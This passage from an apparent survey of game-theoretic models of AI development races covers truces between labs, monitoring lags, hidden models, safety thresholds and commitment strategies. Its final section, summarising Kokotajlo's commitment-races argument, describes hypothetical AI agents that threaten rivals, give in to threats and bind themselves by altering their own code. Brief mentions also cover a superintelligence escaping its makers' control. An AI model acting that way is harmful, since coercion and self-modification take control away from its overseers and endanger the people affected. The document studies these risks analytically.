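The disaster cancels out because Tan compares going first only with going second. If both players could hold off and get 0 each, neither would choose −10. He explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while he studies a race already under way, where each side assumes the other will deploy. We can therefore learn little from his result about whether an agreement that both sides trusted would hold. But it explains why warnings of catastrophe may not sway a company that expects its rivals to continue.

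The warnings may even lead a player to deploy sooner if it thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Suppose a player puts the chance of a safe system at 80% if it deploys and 70% if its rival does. If the damage from an unsafe system, D, is 100, deploying first reduces the player's expected loss by 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The rival may also believe that its own system is more likely to be safe, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

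### When one side's pause makes everyone safer

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, a state can gain by pausing even while its rival races. A system built by a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while one built by a pausing state has none. A state that pauses slows down but may still finish first. Because the risk depends on which state finishes first, each state that pauses makes a safe outcome more likely.

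In one example, two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. If both race, the risk of disaster is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins about 82% of the time under one set of the paper's assumptions, and the risk falls to 12.3%. The pausing state's chance of winning safely also falls, from 42.5% to 18.2%. Pausing therefore lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the risk of disaster by 2.7 points, which is worthwhile if a disaster is at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

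These numbers depend on how reliably the faster state wins, which the paper measures with σ, its term for technological uncertainty. A high σ gives a slower state a better chance of winning. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equal states, with a safe victory worth 1.

| σ | Chance that a pausing state beats a racing one | Pausing together is an equilibrium if a disaster costs at least | Pausing is dominant if a disaster costs at least |
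|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.2 | 53 |

As σ approaches zero, a state that pauses alone is certain to lose. Its pause no longer reduces the risk, and no disaster is bad enough to make it pause while the other races. This is the situation in Tan's model. The two papers reach opposite conclusions largely because they differ on whether a state can make a disaster less likely by holding back alone.

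Roussel and colleagues also consider unequal states. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. If the harm from a disaster is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the other state races. Extra speed would gain the leader little, but the state behind has almost no chance without it. An American government that took the risk seriously might therefore pause while China tries to catch up.

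Calling the slower strategy a pause is slightly misleading. A state that stopped work completely could not win, so it could not replace a dangerous system with its own safe one. Stopping would reduce the risk only if the rival also became more careful, or if two racers were more dangerous than one. The researchers acknowledge that a loser might carry on and build a second dangerous system. Each extra racer would then add risk, which strengthens the argument for pausing.

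Whether governments think a disaster would be bad enough to deter them from racing is a separate question. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, and cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. Such polls show that people are worried, but not how they would weigh a disaster against losing to China. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the same research group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

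### Trust and the security dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual reasons for racing but argue that they support restraint. Advocates of a race assume that the first state with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own maker if it escaped control. Even if it didn't, whoever controlled it might have enough power to end democracy at home.

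If these dangers are large enough, mutual restraint is the best outcome for each state, and a state races only if it believes the other will. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. They address people who expect superintelligence to decide a war. A government that expects AI to bring only moderate advantages has less to fear from an accident or an attack, and might still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

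How much trust each side needs in a stag hunt also depends on the payoffs. In the earlier table with C at 2, North gains 0.1 by pausing if South pauses and loses 0.15 by pausing if South races, so it should pause only if it thinks South is at least 60% likely to pause. If C is 3, 14% is enough.

The August essay points out that how bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect when the game becomes a stag hunt. But it does affect how much the players need to trust each other. Suppose, in the essay's model, that the chance of a disaster is 20% and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be 62% sure. People who fear Chinese domination can therefore agree that the race is a stag hunt and still think it too risky to pause.

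States often lack this trust because they can't tell what their rivals want. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Abraham and colleagues trace this account of arms races to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who published it in 1978. The problem is worst when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones.

Suppose North and South both rate the harm from a disaster at 2, but South thinks there is an even chance that North rates it at only 1. If North's rating were 1, it would race whatever South chose, so South can be at most 50% sure that North will pause. South would need to be at least 60% sure to pause itself, so it races. North sees this and may conclude that South is reckless, although both would have preferred to pause.

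AI makes it hard to judge a rival's intentions and strength. A program that finds flaws in software can serve an attacker or a defender. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Measurements of its abilities are also imprecise, so two governments may each believe that they are ahead, or that they are about to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues add that states might act hastily in a crisis because they fear a first strike, even if the fear is mistaken.

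Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. This looks doubtful in 2026, when companies that sell coding assistants also use them, and often the same kind of chips, to develop their next models. If superintelligence grows out of commercial products, an agreement would have to cover those products too.

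### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

The players so far have cared only about their own results, but military planners often care about the gap between their country's capability and a rival's. Suppose a state's security is its own capability minus a weight ψ times its rival's. A state ignores its rival's strength if ψ is 0 and cares only about the difference if ψ is 1, which makes the game zero-sum.

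The same formula applies to North and South if we subtract ψ times the rival's payoff from each player's own. At C = 2, racing alone gives North 0.4 and South −0.4. With ψ at 0.5, North values this result at 0.6, because it counts South's loss as a gain. It values a shared pause at only 0.25, because South benefits too. North therefore prefers racing alone, which makes the stag hunt a prisoner's dilemma. A ψ of just over 0.11 is enough to cause this change.

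| Weight on the rival's payoff, ψ | Pausing together is an equilibrium if C is at least | Pausing is dominant if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 37.5 | 75.5 |
| 1 | Never | Never |

In the last row, the disaster drops out of the calculation, as it does in Tan's model, but here it does so because it hurts both sides equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. This makes little sense if the disaster would kill everyone, since a government that wants to be stronger than its rival presumably also wants to survive.

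A more plausible version applies the weight only to the prize, so North resents South's victories but gains nothing from South's destruction. Even with a weight of 1, pausing together becomes an equilibrium when C reaches 4 and a dominant strategy for each side when C reaches 8. Intense rivalry makes a pause harder to reach, but it rules one out only if the rivals also value each other's ruin in a shared catastrophe.

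### Are the United States and China racing at all?

American politicians often speak as if the race had already begun. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and, citing Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describe the race as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American haste could provoke it to start.

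A commenter on *The Selfish Moratorium* made a similar argument, saying that Chinese policy documents emphasise spreading cheap models and using AI in factories. China's small share of the world's AI computing capacity fits a choice not to race, but it could also mean that China wants to race and can't buy enough chips because of American export restrictions.

There is also evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used his announcement to argue that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. But a company's plan doesn't establish what its government's policy is. Investment on that scale also pays for ordinary commercial services, and Anthropic alone has committed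 about eight times as much.

American policy is not entirely settled either. In 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. A government could pursue that lead by helping businesses and the armed forces adopt existing AI, with less risk of losing control of a new system.

If China really isn't racing, America can't justify racing by arguing that China will. In the example with C at 2, the best response to a rival that pauses is to pause. But with C at 1, the United States would race whatever China did, so better information about China's intentions wouldn't change its choice. And a country that isn't racing to superintelligence hasn't necessarily paused. Alibaba's best model in May was about six months behind the leaders, so if American companies stopped and Chinese companies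 carried on as before, the Chinese companies could take the lead.

Other critics accept that the competitors are hurrying but question whether it benefits them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good for the participants, even from a selfish point of view. *Against racing to AGI* claims that advocates of racing underestimate the dangers, overestimate the private benefits and overlook the alternatives. On this view, fast development shows what companies and governments believe about their payoffs, but those beliefs may be wrong. A government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will race even against a rival that would have kept an agreement to pause.

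## When rivals can slow down together, and what they must know

An AI company that breaks a truce will face the same rivals at the next release, and they can retaliate. The threat of retaliation can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

In the earlier game, North and South each decide whether to adopt a costly technique. Suppose they now rent it for a year at a time. Each company nets $9 billion a year if neither rents it and $6 billion if both do. If only one rents it, that company nets $13 billion and the other nets $4 billion. In any single year, each company earns more by renting, whatever the other does.

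Now suppose each company declines until either one rents, and then rents every year after that. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. If North rents first, it gains $4 billion this year and loses $3 billion in every later year. Let δ be what a dollar next year is worth to North today. The later losses are then worth 3δ/(1 − δ) billion dollars today, which is at least 4 if δ is at least 4/7. A company that values next year's dollar at 58 cents therefore does better by declining. The threat to keep renting is credible because renting is each company's best response when it expects the other to rent.

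The plan fails if both companies know when the game will end. Nothing deters either company from abandoning the plan in the last year, so both will abandon it then, whatever has happened before. That means they have nothing to lose by abandoning it the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A contest with a finish line has a similar problem, since nobody can retaliate if abandoning the plan wins a company the contest.

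How quickly South notices also matters. The monitoring lag is the time one side takes to discover what its rival has done. If South takes two years to find out, North collects the extra $4 billion twice before its losses begin, and δ has to be at least 0.76. With a four-year lag, δ has to be at least 0.87.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a shared disaster to a game in which rivals can respond to each other. Each of two companies chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total distance it has covered. A safety threshold, which represents the most advanced system people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed g below 1. A disaster can strike only when the more advanced company is above the threshold, and the hazard rate can grow with how far above it the company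 is. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good.

Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. A company's profits are proportional to exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time.

Suppose the companies start level, on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5. With a discount rate of 3, each dollar of current profit is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. This is below 1 because the discount rate is high. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh convert the growing danger into an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would lower the value of racing by the same amount. Here it is 0.9, so each dollar of current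 profit is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345, if both race.

Both companies would rather pace, but slowing down reduces a company's growth. A company that slows alone from 1 to 0.5 loses (1 − g)α = 1.0 in growth. If both slow by that much, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss. These two losses are the cutoffs between three regions.

| Effective hazard | Best choice | Which strategies are equilibria |
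|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race, even if the rival would pace | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Pace if the rival will pace, race if it will race | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | A leader slows down even if its rival races | Only pacing |

In the lowest region, promises to pace can't hold. A company that races alone faces the same danger as in a joint race, since the danger depends on the most advanced company. It also earns at least as much as in a joint race, because its rival can at most draw level. Each company can therefore guarantee itself at least the payoff from a joint race, which in this region is higher than the payoff from pacing.

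At an effective hazard of 0.9, the companies are in the middle region, which resembles the stag hunt. Suppose North is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and South is behind at 0.10. If North paces while South races, South catches up after 0.2 units of time, and North earns 0.150 per dollar of its initial profit in the meantime. If both then pace, the remaining time is worth another 0.220 to North, for a total of 0.370. If both then race, it is worth only 0.189, for a total of 0.3396. Racing from the start would have given North 0.3448. Slowing down is therefore a good decision for North if South paces after catching up, and a slightly bad one if South keeps racing.

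Above the upper cutoff, North would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, because it values the added safety more than the lead it loses. Only a leader can gain safety this way. If a company is level with a racing rival, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, since the rival's models would still be above the threshold.

Pacing also requires the companies to start near the threshold. If they are well above it, their existing models remain dangerous, so they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, two companies that are level prefer to wait only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. If safety is further behind than that, both do better by racing on, even though they would have kept a truce earlier.

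Faster progress in safety makes a truce easier because the companies give up less growth by pacing.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Pacing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least | Racing stops being one if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Patience helps too, because the worst dangers of a race come late. If rivalry increases, with β rising from 1 to 1.5, each company suffers more from its rival's progress. Racing together becomes less profitable, so the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 and a truce can hold at lower levels of danger. The upper cutoff stays at 1.0 because a company still gives up as much by slowing down alone. Each company also still needs to expect the other to slow down.

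Fudenberg and Koh find that if the companies are patient and the returns to development are high, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development and both get higher payoffs than from pacing.

### How late the discovery can come

So far, each company can see the other's progress immediately, but real companies have unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each new model stays hidden for a fixed time L before the company releases it. A company that secretly races builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. If the rival then races too, both move at full speed and the lead remains.

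Suppose each company plans to pace, but to race forever if it discovers that the other has stopped pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives the payoffs below, counted from the release of the first secretly accelerated model.

| Monitoring lag, L | Payoff from secret racing | Payoff from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
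| 0.2 | 0.372 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | 0.389 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| Rival never finds out | 0.417 | 0.400 |

The longest lag at which pacing holds is about 0.61. It would be 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 and zero at 0.5, where the companies are indifferent between pacing and racing together. As the hazard approaches 1.0, the longest lag grows without limit. Above that level, even a company that its rival would never catch racing does better by pacing, because racing would put its own profits at risk.

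The longest lag is 0.61 units of time, and its length in years depends on how long a unit is. If one unit is ten years, the companies discount by 30% a year, the hazard is 9% a year and the longest lag is about six years. If one unit is one year, the longest lag is about seven months, but the discount rate is 300% a year, which is far too high to be realistic. The example shows why a limit exists, but it doesn't estimate the limit for AI.

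Both sides racing is also an equilibrium, however long the discovery lag and however great the danger. If the two start level and South will race regardless, North loses profits by slowing and doesn't reduce the risk. Quicker discovery can therefore protect a truce that both sides expect, but it won't lead them to expect one.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators work inside them and report on unreleased models. They say METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, might do this. A company might welcome an evaluator out of self-interest, since rivals have less reason to race against a company whose progress they can see.

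Two of the model's assumptions probably make the limit too strict or too loose for real companies. The first is that a secret lead lasts until a disaster, but the record on Epoch AI's index has changed hands every three or four months. If rivals can catch up that quickly, a company gains less by racing in secret, and a truce can survive a longer lag. The second is that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody before its release. A company that uses an unreleased system to speed up its own research benefits earlier and also exposes others to some of the danger earlier.

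A grim trigger also makes no allowance for measurement error. The uncertainty range around Claude Fable 5's score on Epoch AI's index covers about nine months of progress at the recent pace. A company could look as if it had broken a truce when it hadn't, and its rivals would then race forever. A milder response, such as racing for one release and then returning to the truce, would limit the damage from a false alarm but deter real violations less.

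### When stopping is final

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can't restart development once they stop, since a company that stops may lose its research teams and equipment. Each company therefore decides only when to stop. After that, it keeps earning from the technology it has but never improves it. The danger comes from developing new technology and ends when both companies have stopped.

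Suppose the two companies are level and one considers developing a little further while the other's technology stays frozen. In one version of the paper's shared-prize example, the company's profits grow at a rate of 0.8 per unit of new technology, with 0.3 coming from growth in the prize and 0.5 from taking a larger share. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units. Beyond that point, further development isn't worth the risk, even for a company that expects to pull ahead of a frozen rival.

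Development then has to stop by 3.5 if each company can see immediately when the other stops, and if it is common knowledge that both are rational. This means that each is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. At 3.5, North can reason that if it stops, South will see this and have no reason to continue. North therefore stops, which ends the danger.

Development also can't stop too early. A company whose rival never got beyond the starting point would stop at about 1.9, because by then it would have most of the prize. In every equilibrium, the more advanced company goes at least that far. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these numbers, both companies go to 3.5.

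A bounded race can still be very dangerous. With this hazard rate, the total chance of a disaster is 44% if development stops at 1.9 and 78% if it stops at 3.5. Skilled, well-informed companies that can watch each other perfectly may therefore accept nearly twice the risk that a single company would.

With two companies, the argument requires only that North know South will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh note that it extends to more companies, but the chain of knowledge gets longer. With three, the first to stop must expect the second to stop, and the second will stop only if it expects the third to stop.

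### Waiting for the other side to stop

Now suppose a company learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The company that stops first falls behind in the meantime, while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which the hazard rate stays constant at 1. If the unit of time is a year, a race lasts one year on average before disaster strikes, and the companies discount future profits by 10% a year. For each dollar of current yearly profit, a company gets these amounts if the average delay is two years:

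| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.00 |
| The rival stops now, and the company stops when it finds out | 5.45 |
| The company stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.24 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The company stops now, and the rival never stops | 0.74 |

Both companies want the race to end, but each would rather stop second than first. This is a war of attrition, a game in which two sides hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off the longer it lasts. They may therefore race longer than they would under perfect observation.

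When news travels quickly, a company gains little by holding out, because its rival's stop soon becomes visible, yet it bears the full risk of a disaster for as long as neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast enough monitoring, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. If news travels very slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although other equilibria still end in a stop. In the example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years. The delay must be this long because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival will respond in time.

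### When the rival might never stop

The results so far assume that each company is certain its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever it sees. Such a rival might be reckless, or its leaders might think the danger is imaginary. Trust here means the probability a company assigns to its rival being rational.

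With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster if trust is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which rational companies stop at once and another in which they race forever. Above 17%, stopping at once remains an equilibrium, but racing forever with certainty does not. Two rational companies might still both race forever, but the chance falls quickly as trust rises, and is at most 4.4% at 50% trust.

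These thresholds are low because racing in this example is close to suicide. When the danger is smaller, companies lose more by stopping alone and gain less by stopping together. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless trust reaches about 38%. Stopping may therefore be hardest when the technology is dangerous enough to justify it but not dangerous enough to make it an easy choice.

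Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also means a company loses less by waiting to see what its rivals do. The table shows a company's average payoff from four plans if trust is about 8%.

| Average delay | Stop now, expecting a rational rival to stop now too | Keep going until there is proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first, with a rational rival following when it finds out | Race forever against a rival that also races |
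|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, waiting for proof is too risky, so two rational companies can agree to stop now and each will keep its word. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because a company does worse by stopping first than by racing. With a one-year delay, a company does better by letting the other stop and waiting for the news. Both reason this way, so they can't stop together. Neither will stop first, so both race to disaster. With a three-month delay, a company does better by stopping first than by racing, because a rational rival will follow soon, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

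In this example, faster detection rules out the joint stop once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, but it rules out racing forever only once the delay falls below about seven months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave the companies worse off. If trust is below about 5%, a company won't stop first even if detection is instant.

The later paper's result on hidden models is consistent with this. In that paper, the companies begin with a truce and can speed up again at any time, so quick discovery mainly deters cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, they begin by racing and must decide who will take an irreversible step, so quick discovery also rewards whoever waits. An inspection system might therefore be more useful for keeping a truce than for starting one.

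The value of equal skill here depends on whether each company knows the other has it. Two perfectly rational companies with 8% trust and a one-year delay race until disaster strikes, but they could stop at once if each knew for certain that the other was rational. Their skill, the technology and the danger are the same in both cases. In rock-paper-scissors, knowing that a rival is skilled only gives a company a reason to play safe, whereas in this race that knowledge can be worth more than everything the company would earn by racing.

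A company may find it hard to convince rivals that it would pause if they did. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements should raise trust a little, but a company that meant to keep racing might say the same, hoping its rivals would stop.

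### Knowing how capable the rival is

A company may also be unsure how advanced its rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning that a rival is close behind can make a race more dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this usually reverses when a small lead matters less to the outcome. Their formula shows why. If North's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety level, is k and South's is j, North wins with probability

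exp(mk) / [exp(mk) + exp(mj)]

where m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, luck alone determines the winner. As m grows, the side with the higher performance becomes almost certain to win.

Suppose two states know they are exactly level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. Balancing this gain against the greater risk of disaster gives an equilibrium safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1, where e is again enmity, set at 0.9 in the table.

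| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Risk of disaster between level rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% |

Being evenly matched is harmless at the top of the table because cutting corners hardly improves a state's odds of winning. Secrecy is dangerous because weak states that don't know how far behind they are gamble on a win. Publishing everyone's capabilities discourages those gambles, but it encourages corner-cutting among states that turn out to be evenly matched. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, the second effect becomes larger than the first at the 65% mark mentioned earlier, where m is 6.

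The states are at least as safe if none of them knows any state's capabilities, including its own. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether it needs to gamble. This is of little practical use, because a company can hardly avoid learning what its own models can do.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments could predict when a bomb would be ready. The United States hid its research and raised spending on it to 0.4% of national income by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that states accept more risk once they can see what extra effort will achieve. But the United States was at war by then, which gave it other reasons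 to hurry and keep its work secret.

Openness about AI capabilities could be useful while progress is hard to predict but become dangerous near a finish line. In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI labs published results on capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path of research. The labs may also have had commercial reasons to invest in safety, so the observation is consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues' model but doesn't confirm it.

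In these models, no one can respond to a rival's choice, so information about an evenly matched rival can only change how tempting it is to cut corners. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same information lets a company that sees a rival break the truce respond before the rival's lead grows large. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that information could play a different role when states can base their choices on each other's behaviour. Whether openness makes AI development safer therefore depends partly on whether the companies have a truce to protect. Evaluators who reveal that one company has sped up help to keep a truce, but without one, a public ranking that shows two companies neck and neck may make both hurry.

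Unequal rivals might use what they know to make a trade. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the side that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues see something similar in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with the skills to build weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, did not join the race. For a country unlikely to catch up, access to peaceful technology was worth more than a dangerous attempt to do so.

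### Two companies, a known danger and safety that arrives by itself

This account began with nine AI developers, but Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two. Having more rivals makes trust much harder, because the danger can persist if even one company never stops. If a company thinks each of its eight rivals has an independent 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all eight are rational is only 43%. More companies also mean more laboratories where someone could race in secret.

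The companies in these models also agree on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose instead that North believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and South believes it is 0.4. South will race whatever North does, and showing South that North is rational won't help, because they disagree about the technology. Even a smaller disagreement shortens the monitoring lag that a truce can withstand. If South puts the hazard at 0.7, the lag can be no more than 0.20, even though North would tolerate 0.61. The more optimistic company sets the limit, so research that brought estimates of the danger closer together could help sustain a truce as much as faster inspection.

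In this calculation, the companies consider only the danger to their own profits. An accident that killed many people but left its maker in business would hardly affect the choice between racing and pacing. Fudenberg and Koh mention that companies would pace more readily if they bore some of society's losses. Otherwise, a technology can be dangerous enough for the public to want a truce while racing is still the only equilibrium for the companies.

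Their safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead makes safety knowledge depend on research. In the baseline, half of this knowledge arrives without any computing power set aside for safety. The other half depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, and quadrupling that share makes safety knowledge grow 1.5 times as fast. A company that pauses development can therefore use the time to make later models safer. If faster research raised g from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and pacing would be the only equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9.

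But if everyone benefits from safety research, each company would like its rivals to pay for it. Some of that research may also require more advanced AI systems, so a pause would slow the threshold's advance too. Neither problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because no one in it has to produce safety.

Gan also questions whether the time available to respond stays the same. In the example, a rival is six months behind a leader that has paused, and the leader's discoveries account for 81% of the rival's initial progress. The rival would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both sides keep installing computers during a pause, so a rival that kept to the agreement for two years and then started racing in secret would need only 5.7 months.

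A shorter warning requires more monitoring, and there is a limit to what countries will pay for it. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the cost exceeds the benefit after 18.9 months, and the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and a scenario of very fast AI progress, but the same pressure should exist whenever a pause covers AI development but lets the supply of computing power grow.

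The problem is worse when the rival has as much computing power as the leader. A rival six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

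## Commitments, threats and sabotage when both sides use them

A truce works because each side fears what its rival will do later. A player can also influence a rival in advance by visibly giving up some of its own options. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the standard example, a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window, so only the other driver can swerve to avoid a crash.

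### Committing first

Suppose North and South are each considering a data centre in a region with enough spare electricity for only one. The table shows their payoffs in billions of dollars, with North's first.

| | South: holds off | South: builds |
|---|---|---|
| **North: holds off** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **North: builds** | 5, 1 | −1, −1 |

This is a game of chicken. If North can bind itself to build before South decides, South's best response is to hold off, so North gets $5 billion and South gets $1 billion.

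North can commit to building by signing a contract with a cancellation fee of more than $2 billion, because it will then build regardless of what South does. A press release won't bind North, because if South went ahead anyway, North would save $2 billion by cancelling. The contract can deter South only if South learns of it before making its own decision.

Now suppose both companies can sign such contracts, and neither finds out what the other has done until it has made its own choice. If both sign, both build and each loses $1 billion. If neither signs, they are back in the original game. With nothing to determine who should give way, each builds half the time in equilibrium and averages $2 billion. The decision whether to sign therefore has these payoffs:

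| | South: waits | South: signs |
|---|---|---|
| **North: waits** | 2, 2 | 1, 5 |
| **North: signs** | 5, 1 | −1, −1 |

Deciding whether to sign is itself a game of chicken, played before the decision to build. If nothing distinguishes the companies, each signs 60% of the time, and the chance that both build rises from 25% to 40%. The option to sign would raise North's payoff from $2 billion to $5 billion if only North had it, but when both companies have it, each averages only $1.4 billion. They could avoid this loss with a shared convention about who gives way, such as letting the company that already operates in the region build there.

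### Commitment races

If signing first is an advantage, South wants to sign before North, and North wants to sign earlier still. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could get caught in such a contest. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected results, ignoring how they came to face their current options. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation.

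Which side moves "first" in this argument depends on what each side knows when it decides. An agent that studies its rival's commitments before making its own will adapt to them, so being good at predicting a rival can be a disadvantage. If South never learns about North's contract, the contract can't influence South's decision. But if both companies deliberately avoid learning about each other, both may build.

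Even agents that only want to protect themselves can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define a fair bargain differently. Suppose North and South have to divide $10 billion, of which South can use at most $5 billion, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each side $5 billion. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is $10 billion for North and $5 billion for South, so North gets $6.67 billion and South gets $3.33 billion. If North has committed to the second rule and South to the first, their demands add up to $11.67 billion, and they fight because each regards the other as the bully.

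Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early leaves them less time to think. They may bind themselves before they are wise enough to do it well. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today by pointing out that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, which few people can do. A very powerful system might also have less to fear from retaliation. He has no firm answer to the suggestion that any system foolish enough to fall for this argument would be too foolish to do much harm, which he hopes is true but wouldn't rely on.

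Some defences are gentler than all-out punishment. In the example, South could accept North's demand for $6.67 billion slightly less than 75% of the time. North would then average just under $5 billion, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than South considers fair. But if North has already bound itself to the demand, about a quarter of the negotiations would fail. A compulsory delay before any commitment took effect would give the two sides time to notice that their commitments clash, though each might then wait for the other to withdraw.

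The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could resist its rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, the essay's author found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

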